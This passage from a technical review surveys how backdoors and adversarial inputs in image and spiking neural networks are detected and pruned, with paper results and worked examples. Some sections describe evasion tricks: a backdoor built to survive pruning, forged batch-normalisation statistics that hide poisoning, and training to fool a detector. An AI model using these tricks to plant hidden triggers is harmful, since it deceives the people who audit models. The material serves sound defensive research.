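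Qiu and colleagues report that a shortened version of their method is up to 500 times faster than learning gates. Extracting the full path took 1.4 seconds for AlexNet and 68 seconds for ResNet-50, about 70 and 6 times faster than learning gates. In AlexNet, the last three layers gave nearly all of the detection accuracy for most attacks, so they stopped the calculation after the last few layers. This cut the time to 0.43 seconds for AlexNet and 0.83 seconds for ResNet-50, which is still too slow to check every frame of a car's video.

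### One subnetwork per class

Another way to save time is to learn the gates once per class instead of once per image. *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019) uses nearly the same objective but averages it over many images, half from the chosen class and half from other classes. The gated network only has to preserve the intact network's prediction of whether an image belongs to that class. This produces a subnetwork for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar subnetworks.

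Their detector processes images with the subnetworks, without comparing the gates, and uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the resulting activations are from the typical activations of the nearest class. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary images vary little. Other researchers had already used it with the full network, so the experiment shows what the subnetworks add. In the harder version of the test, Wang, Hu and Su trained the detector only on FGSM, a simple and fast attack, and tested it on three others. The table gives the AUC for the full network, then for the subnetworks.

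| Images | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.989, 0.991 | 0.781, 0.825 | 0.939, 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.964, 0.958 | 0.820, 0.778 | 0.910, 0.926 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.954, 0.964 | 0.722, 0.788 | 0.867, 0.911 |

The subnetworks were better in seven of the nine comparisons, but mostly by a small margin, so most of the detection performance comes from the distance measure. Performance on unfamiliar attacks varied widely. A detector trained on FGSM easily caught BIM, which is a repeated form of FGSM, but DeepFool was much harder to detect. The subnetworks' AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.825 to 0.919 when the training data included DeepFool.

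### Paths chosen to catch anomalies

The methods so far first find units that support a prediction, then test whether those units can expose an attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, search directly for units that are useful for detection. Their "critical detection path" has exactly one unit per layer, so in a five-layer network it reduces an image to five activations. If a unit is a channel, its activation is the channel's average over the image.

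The search starts from a random path for one class. The program collects the activations of that class's training images along the path and fits a boundary around them as tightly as possible. It then tests the boundary on a mixture of normal and anomalous images. The path's score is the share of anomalies that fall outside the boundary when the threshold is set so that 95% of the normal images pass. The program then replaces the unit in one random layer with another unit from the same layer. It keeps the new path if the score improves and otherwise goes back to the old one. The search stops after 5,000 such replacements.

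A single path misses some anomalies that other paths detect, so Zhao and colleagues found 21 paths for each class and combined their results by voting. Most of the benefit came from the first three paths.

The tests used networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and included two kinds of anomaly besides adversarial images. Out-of-distribution inputs are real pictures of a kind the network never learned, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Noise inputs are random pixels or "fooling images", which are meaningless pictures designed to produce a confident answer. The AUC was between 0.978 and 1.000 on out-of-distribution inputs and at least 0.996 on noise.

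Adversarial images were harder to detect, and the results depended on the examples available during the search. The table shows the percentage of attacks on ResNet44, a CIFAR-10 network, that the detector caught while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues kept their own boundaries and voting but used 21 paths drawn at random from the effective paths of Qiu and colleagues.

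| Attack | Search used FGSM only | Search used all five attacks | Random picks from effective paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 93.4 | 99.5 | 93.3 |
| JSMA | 88.8 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| CW | 30.9 | 85.0 | 33.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.6 | 84.7 | 33.1 |

On this network, paths found with FGSM generalise well to PGD and JSMA but not to CW and DeepFool, where the detector missed more than two-thirds of the attacks. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that these paths generalise well to other attacks is therefore only partly supported here. Searching with FGSM alone was also no better than picking at random from effective paths, which need no anomalous examples. The search helped when it used examples of the attacks that the detector was later tested on. Even then, a detector with a high AUC could miss many attacks. In the house-number version of the test, the ResNet20 detector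 had an AUC of 0.908 but caught only 59% of DeepFool images at the same false-alarm rate.

In the same comparison, the original effective-path detector did no better than guessing on fooling images, with an AUC between 0.42 and 0.54. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a network classifies a meaningless image with high confidence, the path looks like that of a normal image. When they replaced the similarity score with their boundaries but still took the units from effective paths, the AUC on the same images rose to at least 0.996. How strongly the units respond was evidently more informative here than which units belong to the path.

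The methods differ in where they need examples of anomalies:

| Method | To choose the path | To train the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gates for each image | No | Yes |
| Effective paths | No | Yes, to weight the layers |
| Class-specific subnetworks | No | Yes, to weight the layers |
| Critical detection paths | Yes | No, normal images only |

All four methods need some anomalous examples. A defender can generate adversarial images but still has to guess which attacks will come. Zhao and colleagues also list the time the search takes as a limitation. A run of 5,000 mutations took 1.6 hours for the digit network and 8.5 hours for ResNet20 on house numbers, though the search is done before deployment. They tested only image classifiers. *NeuroTrace* (2026) applies a related approach to malware as well as images, representing each prediction as a graph of how signals pass through the network.

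### Did the network really use these units?

A set of units can reproduce a prediction even if it isn't the set that originally produced it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a problem for methods that search for the smallest set of units sufficient for a prediction, because removing one unit changes the input to later units and can switch on an inactive one.

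Suppose a logit equals 2A + B, where A = 1 and B = ReLU(2 − 3A). In the intact network, B is ReLU(−1) = 0, and A supplies the whole logit of 2. If a pruning program removes A, B becomes ReLU(2) = 2 and the logit is still 2. The program would report B as the critical unit, although B contributed nothing to the original answer.

To test how many originally inactive units a path can include, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning program that removes the least important units but never one that is already inactive. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the units remained. About 69% of the units in the resulting paths had been inactive in the intact network. The figure was only about 8% for Distillation Guided Routing when its gates started at 1, a value Wang and colleagues had chosen without discussing its effect. With random starting values, the paths overlapped less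 with the originally active units.

Khakzar and colleagues propose to select units by their contribution to the output of the intact network. One version uses the gradient shortcut from the earlier sections, the activation multiplied by the gradient. Another averages the gradient while the unit's activation rises from zero to its actual value:

c = a · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂a dα

where a is the activation, F is the network's output and α runs from 0 to 1. The averaging corrects the error that the simple gradient makes when a network is confident. In the previous section's example, where the gradient predicted an effect of only 0.015, the integral gives the exact value, 0.498. In practice, Khakzar and colleagues approximate it with 50 steps. Under both versions, an inactive unit has a contribution of zero and cannot enter the path.

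They then generated images that produced the strongest response from each path. For a photograph of figs, the paths chosen by contribution led to images of figs, while most of the pruned paths led to something like noise. But the gates that started at 1 did preserve features of the photograph.

This criticism matters less for detection than for explanation. Detection only requires signatures that differ between ordinary and adversarial images, and artificial paths can still differ reliably. But an analyst who treats a path as a list of the units responsible for an answer could flag units that did not contribute to it. Selecting units by contribution avoids this mistake.

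### Attackers who know about the detector

The experiments above all used standard attacks, which are not designed to evade a detector. This is a serious gap, because defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. Qiu and colleagues mention MagNet, an earlier detector that other researchers defeated with slightly larger changes to the images.

*Ptolemy* (2020), whose detector also uses activation paths, does include such a test. Its developers designed attacks specifically to defeat the detector. It still caught these attacks, but generally less accurately than it caught ordinary ones. The developers describe the attacks as a best effort, so the test does not rule out stronger ones.

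### Triggered inputs

The detectors in this section flag tampered images and assume that the model's weights are sound. An alarm does not identify a poisoned unit, and the models in these experiments had none. In the toy example, the adversarial image moved the path from h3 to h1, which is a healthy unit.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, applied the gates to models that did contain backdoors. They noticed that many backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers fail if the trigger moves. For a VGG-19 with a small square as its trigger, flipping the image horizontally lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1.1%. To understand why, they learned the gates for three versions of each image: clean, triggered, and triggered but then flipped or shrunk. They calculated how strongly the gates correlated in each layer, over 100 samples.

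The triggered images had different paths from the clean ones. When the triggered images were flipped or shrunk, their paths resembled those of clean images, and the network again gave the right answer. Li and colleagues also studied a version of the attack that survives such changes. Under that attack, triggered images had the same paths whether or not they were altered, and those paths differed from those of clean images.

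A trigger therefore changes the critical path, as it does in the toy classifier. But Li and colleagues used the gates to explain the attack and did not build a detector from them, so there is no AUC or false-alarm rate. The change is also hard to attribute to the backdoor itself. Gates in the later layers depend on the predicted class, which differs between a triggered image and its clean version, so the path would change somewhat even if the network reached the target label through ordinary units. Separating the two effects would require comparing triggered images with genuine images of the target class, which Li and colleagues did not do.

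If a defender catches a triggered image, its gates could help locate the backdoor, as the gate of h2 does in the toy table. But before deployment, the defender usually has only clean images, and the gate of h2 is zero on those. A zero gate is not suspicious by itself, since about 86% of the channels in a healthy VGG-16 are also outside the path of a typical image. Some researchers instead use critical paths to judge a whole model, as the section "Can evidence from units show that a whole model is poisoned?" explains.

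## Do a backdoor unit's activations give it away?

The backdoor unit in the toy classifier, h2, outputs zero on every clean image and becomes active only when the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues observed units like this in networks they had poisoned. A unit that stays near zero on clean inputs is called dormant. A defender can find dormant units without ablating anything, by running clean inputs through the network and recording how active each unit is. One of the earliest unit-level defences relies on dormancy.

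### Removing the quietest units

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the fact that a backdoored network learns a second task without losing accuracy on the first. They infer that the network had spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies units that clean inputs leave unused. Their defence has four steps:

1. Run clean validation inputs through the network and record the average activation of each unit.
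2. Remove the unit with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4% in their experiments.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network, which means training it a little further on clean data.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer, because removing units there affects the network's behaviour more. They tested the defence on three backdoored networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

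| Task and trigger | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77 | 13 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

The full defence lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and on traffic signs accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. The traffic-sign attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. Its success rate is the share of the network's clean accuracy lost when the trigger is present, so the 28.8% is hard to compare with the other two results.

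Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed units that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changed nothing. It then removed units that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate dropped sharply while clean accuracy held steady. Finally, it reached units that clean inputs use, and it stopped when clean accuracy fell. A defender without the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, so they can detect only the start of the third phase. The method therefore keeps pruning until clean accuracy falls and relies on fine-tuning to repair the damage.

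Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a backdoor because it changes a unit's weights only if some training input activates the unit. In the toy classifier, h2 is zero on all clean images, so the gradient for its weights is also zero and training doesn't change them. Fine-tuning alone did remove the face network's backdoor, probably because that backdoor depended in part on weights that clean images also use.

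### Quiet harmless units and busy backdoor units

Dormancy is a useful guide for pruning but weak evidence against any particular unit. In the three networks, the attack success rate collapsed only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units. The last convolutional layer of the speech network has 256 units, so they had to remove at least 174 of them. Many of these were the harmless units of the first phase. Pruning still works despite this imprecision because removing an unused unit does not reduce the network's accuracy. The section "How often do these measures name the right units?" reports how well dormancy identifies known backdoor units.

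A backdoor can also use units that are active on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues showed this by designing an attack against their own pruning step. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant units and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the same units learn both the original task and the backdoor. The attacker then puts the removed units back and lowers their biases to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes the least active units first will remove these instead of the ones that carry the backdoor.

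In the face network produced this way, about 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. Both kinds of input activated the same remaining units. Pruning eventually stopped the attack, but by then clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

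Adding fine-tuning to pruning reduced the attack success rate to zero on faces and speech and to 36.6% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues explain that clean data activates these backdoor units, so training can change their weights. Their figures don't fully fit this explanation, because the speech attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning without pruning. Pruning must therefore have done more than remove harmless decoys.

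They suggest two ways a backdoor could work through busy units. The trigger could suppress units that clean inputs activate, or drive a unit far above its usual value, since ReLU has no upper limit. Some clean-label attacks, which leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged, also share ordinary units, as the section "When is there no distinct unit to find?" explains.

If the trigger activates units unusually strongly, a defender could look for high activations instead of low ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes. Because a defender doesn't have the trigger, they reconstructed one by searching for a pattern that changes the network's answers. They compared several summary statistics of the activations in the last convolutional layer, and the trigger raised the maximum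 the most. They then removed units whose activation exceeded a threshold.

This worked only partly. Xu and colleagues started with a threshold of about 32, the highest activation on clean images, but had to lower it to 7 to reduce the attack success rate from 81.6% to 48.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.2%. A stricter threshold reduced the attack success rate to 43.0% but also reduced clean accuracy to 91.4%. The backdoor was evidently not confined to units with activations above the normal range.

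### Two populations in one unit

Average and maximum activations each reduce a unit's behaviour to a single number. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, examine the whole distribution of a unit's values before the non-linear function. Units with values of −0.2 and −5 before ReLU look equally dormant after it. For a channel, Zheng and colleagues take the largest value at any position in the image.

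In a typical unit, these pre-activations form one bell-shaped curve that is close to a Gaussian (normal) distribution, whether or not the images contain the trigger. In a backdoor unit, clean and triggered images form two separate curves. Zheng and colleagues model the values of one unit over a poisoned dataset as

(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where ρ is the poisoned share of the data, N is a Gaussian with the given mean and variance, and the symbols with hats describe the triggered images. In a healthy unit, μ and μ̂ are nearly equal. In a backdoor unit, they are far apart. Zheng and colleagues base this assumption on observation, and they write that their methods work only when it holds.

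They offer two tests, for defenders with different data.

### The entropy test

Suppose a company has trained a network on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. It still has the data, but doesn't know which images contain the trigger. It can run all of them through the network and look for units whose values form two populations. Zheng and colleagues measure this with differential entropy, which describes how spread out and unpredictable a continuous quantity is:

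h = −∫ p(z) · ln p(z) dz

where p is the probability density. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The test therefore rescales each unit's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and treats low entropy as a sign of two populations.

For example, a unit's activations might have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 6 and variance 1 on poisoned images, which make up 10% of the data.

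- The overall mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.
- The overall variance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6² = 4.24, so the standard deviation is about 2.06.
- Each population alone has an entropy of 1.42 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Not knowing which population a value comes from adds 0.33, so the mixture has about 1.74.
- Dividing the values by 2.06 lowers the entropy by ln 2.06, or 0.72, which leaves 1.02.

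A healthy unit with a single Gaussian scores 1.42, which is 0.40 more than the backdoor unit. The rescaling has to use the mean and standard deviation of the mixed data, as Zheng and colleagues describe in their text. One of their formulas uses the symbols for the clean data instead. Taken literally, that formula would give the backdoor unit a score of 1.74, so it would score above the healthy unit instead of below it.

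Low entropy shows that a unit's values are not Gaussian, which can have causes other than a backdoor. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a unit that responds only to horses is high on 10% of the images and low on the rest. If its two populations are also six standard deviations apart, it gets the same score of 1.02 as the backdoor unit, so entropy cannot distinguish the two units.

### The divergence test

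The buyer of a finished model has no poisoned data, but Zheng and colleagues' other test needs only the model and a few clean images. The network must use batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's values during training by their mean and variance. The model stores averages of these statistics for later use. If some training images contained the trigger, a backdoor unit's stored statistics describe a mixture of clean and triggered images, and they will not match what the buyer measures on clean images alone.

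The test measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For two Gaussians it is

D = ln(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2

where μ and σ come from the clean images and μ̃ and σ̃ are the stored values. For the unit in the example, μ = 0, σ = 1, μ̃ = 0.6 and σ̃² = 4.24. The divergence is 0.72 + 0.16 − 0.50 = 0.38, while a healthy unit scores 0. The horse detector also scores 0, because horses are as common among the clean images as they were in training.

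Both signals weaken when the attacker poisons less of the data. Zheng and colleagues used a default of 10%, but the same unit would give these scores at 1%:

| Poisoned share | Entropy (healthy unit: 1.42) | Divergence (healthy unit: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 1.32 | 0.02 |

A small trigger can reduce the divergence further because batch normalisation averages over every position in a channel, whereas the entropy test uses only the largest value. If the trigger changed the values at just 4 of a channel's 64 positions, the divergence at 10% poisoning would drop from 0.38 to about 0.01. The divergence could then distinguish the backdoor unit only if healthy units scored even closer to zero.

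In practice, healthy units do not score exactly zero, because a few clean images give only rough estimates of the mean and variance. A defender may only be able to get clean images from a different source than the training data, which would add another mismatch.

An attacker who supplies the finished model can also remove the evidence. Batch normalisation subtracts the stored mean, divides by the stored standard deviation, then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. The attacker can replace the stored statistics with clean ones and adjust the two learned numbers to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, but the divergence falls to about zero. The test is therefore better suited to models trained on poisoned data than to models from a supplier who may be hostile.

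### The threshold

Neither test has a fixed score above or below which a unit counts as poisoned. Zheng and colleagues compare each unit with the others in its layer:

- Entropy test: prune the unit if its score is below the layer's mean minus u standard deviations.
- Divergence test: prune the unit if its score is above the layer's mean plus u standard deviations.

They set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset with up to 200 classes. They used the same value for every attack on a dataset, so the defender does not have to know the type of attack.

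The rule relies on backdoor units being rare within a layer. Suppose a fraction f of the units share one abnormal score and all the others share a normal one. The abnormal units are then √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations from the mean. This is more than 3 only if f is below 10%, and more than 4 only if f is below about 6%. If backdoor units made up a fifth of the layer, they would be only 2 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule would select none of them, however abnormal their scores. The rule can also select units in a healthy network, since some scores may be outliers by chance.

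### Results by attack

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks and several kinds of trigger. BadNets adds a small patch, and its all-to-all version moves every class to the next one instead of using a single target label. WaNet slightly warps the image, Blended overlays a faint pattern, and Refool imitates a reflection. The input-aware attack generates a trigger from each image. The divergence test used 500 clean images. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

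| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Entropy test | Divergence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.9 | 66.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label | 98.8 | 99.4 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| WaNet | 99.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Blended | 99.6 | 90.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Refool | 98.4 | 76.0 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Input-aware | 97.9 | 16.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Both tests lowered clean accuracy by less than one point in every case, without retraining. Fine-Pruning left four of the seven attacks with success rates above 65%. Pruning by peak activation, the cue that Xu and colleagues proposed, left six above 88%.

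Zheng and colleagues write that their methods bring the attack success rate below 1%, but eight of their 14 CIFAR-10 results are higher. They exclude images of the target class from the rate, so a healthy classifier with 94% accuracy and evenly spread errors would score about 0.7%, rather than the 10% it would score if those images counted. By that standard, some of the Refool backdoor probably remained. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rate after pruning was at most 1.6% for six attacks, but 17.1% and 23.8% for Refool. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the clean and triggered populations are closer together under this attack.

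Removing Refool also required more clean images than removing the other attacks. The divergence test could remove BadNets, Blended and the clean-label backdoor with only ten images. It took 0.39 seconds on 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 14.59 seconds for Fine-Pruning.

These results are good evidence that the backdoor depended on some of the pruned units. Zheng and colleagues tested only backdoors that come from poisoned training data, not attacks that edit the weights directly.

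### Membrane potentials in spiking networks

Reading a signal before the non-linear step can also help in spiking neural networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. Engineers value these networks for their low energy use and often pair them with event cameras, which record brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole frames.

A spiking neuron accumulates its input in an internal value called the membrane potential, which also leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. In a common model with a reset value of zero, the potential before a possible spike is

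H_t = V_(t−1) + (X_t − V_(t−1)) / τ

where V_(t−1) is the potential left from the previous step, X_t is the new input and τ sets the speed of the leak. With τ = 2, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.9, the potential rises through 0.45, 0.68 and 0.79 towards 0.9, but the neuron never fires. With an input of 0.2, it never fires either. The two neurons have the same firing rate of zero, although one is close to its threshold and the other isn't.

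The firing rate is the natural replacement for average activation in a dormancy ranking. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) adapt the pruning step this way, removing the units that fire least on 2,000 clean samples until accuracy drops by four points. The firing rate discards the timing of the spikes, which matters because their attack hides its trigger in the timing of the camera's events.

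In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a backdoor that was not visible in firing rates. They ran clean inputs through a poisoned network that recognises hand gestures. The output neurons for the target class had a much higher membrane potential than in a clean network, but their firing rate was about the same.

The detector built on this finding needs the model's weights but no data. For each class, it starts from random inputs and adjusts them to make that class's average potential exceed every other class's by as much as possible. The largest lead it finds is the class's margin. A backdoor should give the target class an unusually large margin, because a small trigger must override all the ordinary evidence in an image.

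To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, the detector fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. It then calculates

p = 1 − G(r)^K

where r is the largest margin, G(r) is the probability that a value from the fitted curve is below r, and K is the number of classes. The power K allows for the fact that r is the largest of K values. The detector reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, r therefore has to lie above about 99.5% of the fitted curve.

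Li and colleagues tested 10 clean models and 30 poisoned ones on each of three datasets. The poisoned models contained three kinds of trigger: a fixed patch, a moving patch and a pattern generated for each input.

| Dataset | Clean models passed | Poisoned models detected | Target class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128-Gesture | 9 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 8 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
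| N-Caltech101 | 9 of 10 | 28 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

An existing margin-based detector, adapted to use firing rates, caught 26 of the 90 poisoned models. Detection based on membrane potentials caught 88, but it also wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean models, compared with two for firing rates.

This detector tests whether a model as a whole has a backdoor and identifies the target class. It measures the potentials of the output neurons, so it does not locate the hidden units that carry the backdoor. The accompanying repair method does not locate them either, because it puts limits on the inputs to whole layers instead of removing selected neurons.

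Li and colleagues also trained models to evade the detector by penalising a high potential for the target class. This lowered clean accuracy by at least 17 points and weakened the attack, though they tried it only with a fixed patch on the gesture data. Some healthy classifiers pose a harder problem because they can recognise a class from just a few pixels, which the detector cannot distinguish from a response to a trigger without extra tuning. Li and colleagues give N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as an example.

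*T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) reports less favourable results from an independent test. The detector caught most attacks on CIFAR10-DVS but only three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101, and Fine-Pruning usually left the attack success rate above 90%. The test used a different network for N-Caltech101 and included new kinds of trigger, but the detector also missed the older fixed and moving patches on that dataset. The near-perfect detection on N-Caltech101 in the original experiments may therefore depend on the network or the training settings.

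## Does a backdoor unit's sensitivity to weight changes give it away?

The tests in the previous section observe units without changing the network. A defender can also alter the weights and see which units then cause mistakes. Wu and Wang found that small, well-chosen changes to the weights can set off a backdoor on clean images, so the defender doesn't need the trigger. They call their defence Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

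### Perturbing the weights

The method multiplies all of a unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that the unit's output becomes

h = φ((1 + δ) · w · x + (1 + ξ) · b)

where x holds the outputs of the previous layer. Every unit has its own δ and ξ, which must stay between −ε and ε. The limit ε is the budget, and a budget of 0.4 lets weights and biases grow or shrink by up to 40%. An optimiser looks for the values of δ and ξ that raise the loss on clean images the most. This resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the optimiser changes the network and leaves the image alone.

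In the toy classifier, the backdoor unit is h2 = ReLU(u − 1), and u is 0.8 on clean images. Setting δ = +0.4 and ξ = −0.4 changes the weight from 1 to 1.4 and the bias from −1 to −0.6. The unit's output on a clean image then rises from 0 to ReLU(1.4 × 0.8 − 0.6) = 0.52. This raises the target logit from 1 to 1 + 8 × 0.52 = 5.16, which is above 3, so the backdoor fires without its trigger. The table compares this with the most harmful change to each healthy unit, assuming that h1 and h3 have no bias.

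| Unit perturbed | Change | Target logit | Correct logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 3 | Correct |
| h1 | Weights up 40% | 1.4 | 3 | Correct |
| h2 | Weights up 40%, bias down 40% in size | 5.16 | 3 | Hijacked |
| h3 | Weights down 40% | 1 | 1.8 | Correct |

Ablation gave h2 a score of zero on the clean image, but a perturbation can activate the unit, which reveals its strong connection to the target class.

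Healthy networks also make mistakes when perturbed this way, but they need larger changes. If the optimiser perturbs every unit of the toy classifier at once, the poisoned version gives the wrong answer when the budget exceeds about 0.2. For the version without h2, the threshold is 0.5. Wu and Wang found the same pattern in three ResNet-18 models, one healthy and two with backdoors. At every budget, the backdoored models made more errors, and most of their errors were predictions of the target label, whereas the healthy model mainly mistook inputs for another class.

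The extra sensitivity comes from the backdoor, not from the unequal class sizes that poisoning can create. BadNets relabels 5% of the images from the other nine classes of CIFAR-10, which leaves 7,250 images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the rest. Wu and Wang trained a healthy model on equally unbalanced data, using extra genuine images in place of the poisoned ones, and it was hardly more sensitive than the ordinary healthy model. A model poisoned with SIG, an attack that overlays a wave pattern and leaves the class sizes equal, was more sensitive than both healthy models. Some researchers use similar noise to judge a whole model, as the section "Can evidence from units show that a whole model is poisoned?" describes.

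### Learning which units to remove

To decide which units to prune, the method learns a mask m between 0 and 1 for each unit. The mask multiplies the unit's weights, much like the control gates described earlier, but a single set of masks has to work for all images. The optimiser minimises

α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

where L is the loss on clean images and the maximum runs over all perturbations within the budget. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under perturbation. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so the second term carries most of the weight. The procedure is as follows:

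1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Draw a random δ and ξ for each unit from within the budget.
3. Move each δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and cut off anything that exceeds the budget.
4. Adjust the masks to lower the objective, and keep them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 rounds with batches of 128 images.
6. Prune every unit whose mask is below 0.2.

The random draw in step 2 matters for dormant units such as h2. While h2 is inactive, its gradient is zero, so an optimiser starting from δ = ξ = 0 would never find the change in the table. About a quarter of the random starts make h2 slightly active on the clean image, and the optimiser can then follow the gradient to push it further.

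Once the optimiser has found this perturbation, it can protect the network by lowering the mask of h2. The perturbed unit outputs ReLU((m + 0.4) × 0.8 − 0.6), which is zero once m falls to 0.35. Lowering this mask does no harm on clean images. Lowering the mask of h3 would weaken the correct answer under both terms, so that mask stays high. Pruning the toy unit would require a threshold slightly above 0.35. In tests on four real network designs, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 gave high accuracy and a low attack success rate.

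Batch normalisation, the rescaling step from the previous section, can cancel the perturbation. If the optimiser multiplies a unit's weights and bias by 1.4, the unit's values before rescaling are also multiplied by 1.4, and so are their mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same result as before. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the two numbers that batch normalisation applies afterwards, a learned multiplier and a learned constant. They also move the masks to this step.

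### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test used ResNet-18, 500 clean images and a budget of 0.4. The "Blended" attack here mixes random noise into the image. The input-aware attack appears twice, once with one target label and once in an all-to-all version. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The rates exclude images that already belong to the target class, except in the all-to-all attack.

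| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97 | 5.34 | 0.45 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 65.39 | 0.46 |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.49 | 20.73 | 0.88 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88 | 32.36 | 0.86 |
| Clean-label | 99.94 | 3.40 | 3.98 |
| SIG | 94.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

On average, Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered the attack success rate by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47. Fine-Pruning lowered them by 76.33 and 2.00 points. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate removed the backdoors almost as well as Adversarial Neuron Pruning, lowering the attack success rate by 94.55 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 7.04. Adversarial Neuron Pruning does no retraining, so its success must come from the units it removes.

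With only 50 clean images, the average loss of accuracy rose to about 6.5 points, while the attack success rate stayed below 6% for every attack. With 5,000 images, accuracy fell by less than one point in each case.

The perturbations are essential to the method. When Wu and Wang left them out and learned the masks from clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero. Pruning the units with the lowest masks still removed the backdoor eventually, but it also removed units the network needed.

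A stronger perturbation can make pruning less effective, as a test on the Blended attack shows. With a small budget of 0.1 and one gradient step per round, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time after pruning. Ten steps reduced this to 0.9%. With the usual budget of 0.4, one step reduced the success rate to 0.46%, but ten steps reduced it only to 31%, even though 296 units were pruned instead of 233. Wu and Wang explain that many more units become sensitive under a large perturbation, so the method can no longer distinguish those that carry the backdoor. They also suspect that some of the pruned units are sensitive but unrelated to the backdoor.

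The defender cannot see the attack success rate, so they cannot use it to choose the budget. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor in a model and tuning the settings on that model. On ResNet-18, their settings for BadNets also worked for the Blended attack. But on MobileNetV2, a budget of 0.4 was too large for the optimisation to converge, and they had to halve it.

### A score from the weights alone

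In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues, who also developed the entropy and divergence tests, propose a score that requires no images. They reason that a small trigger has to cause a large change inside the network, so a backdoor channel should react strongly to small changes in the input. Their score concerns how a changed image affects the channel, whereas Adversarial Neuron Pruning measures how changed weights affect the network's output.

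The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the constant is 3, a change of size 0.1 in the input changes the output by at most 0.3. For a deep network, the exact constant is hard to calculate, but an upper bound follows from the weights:

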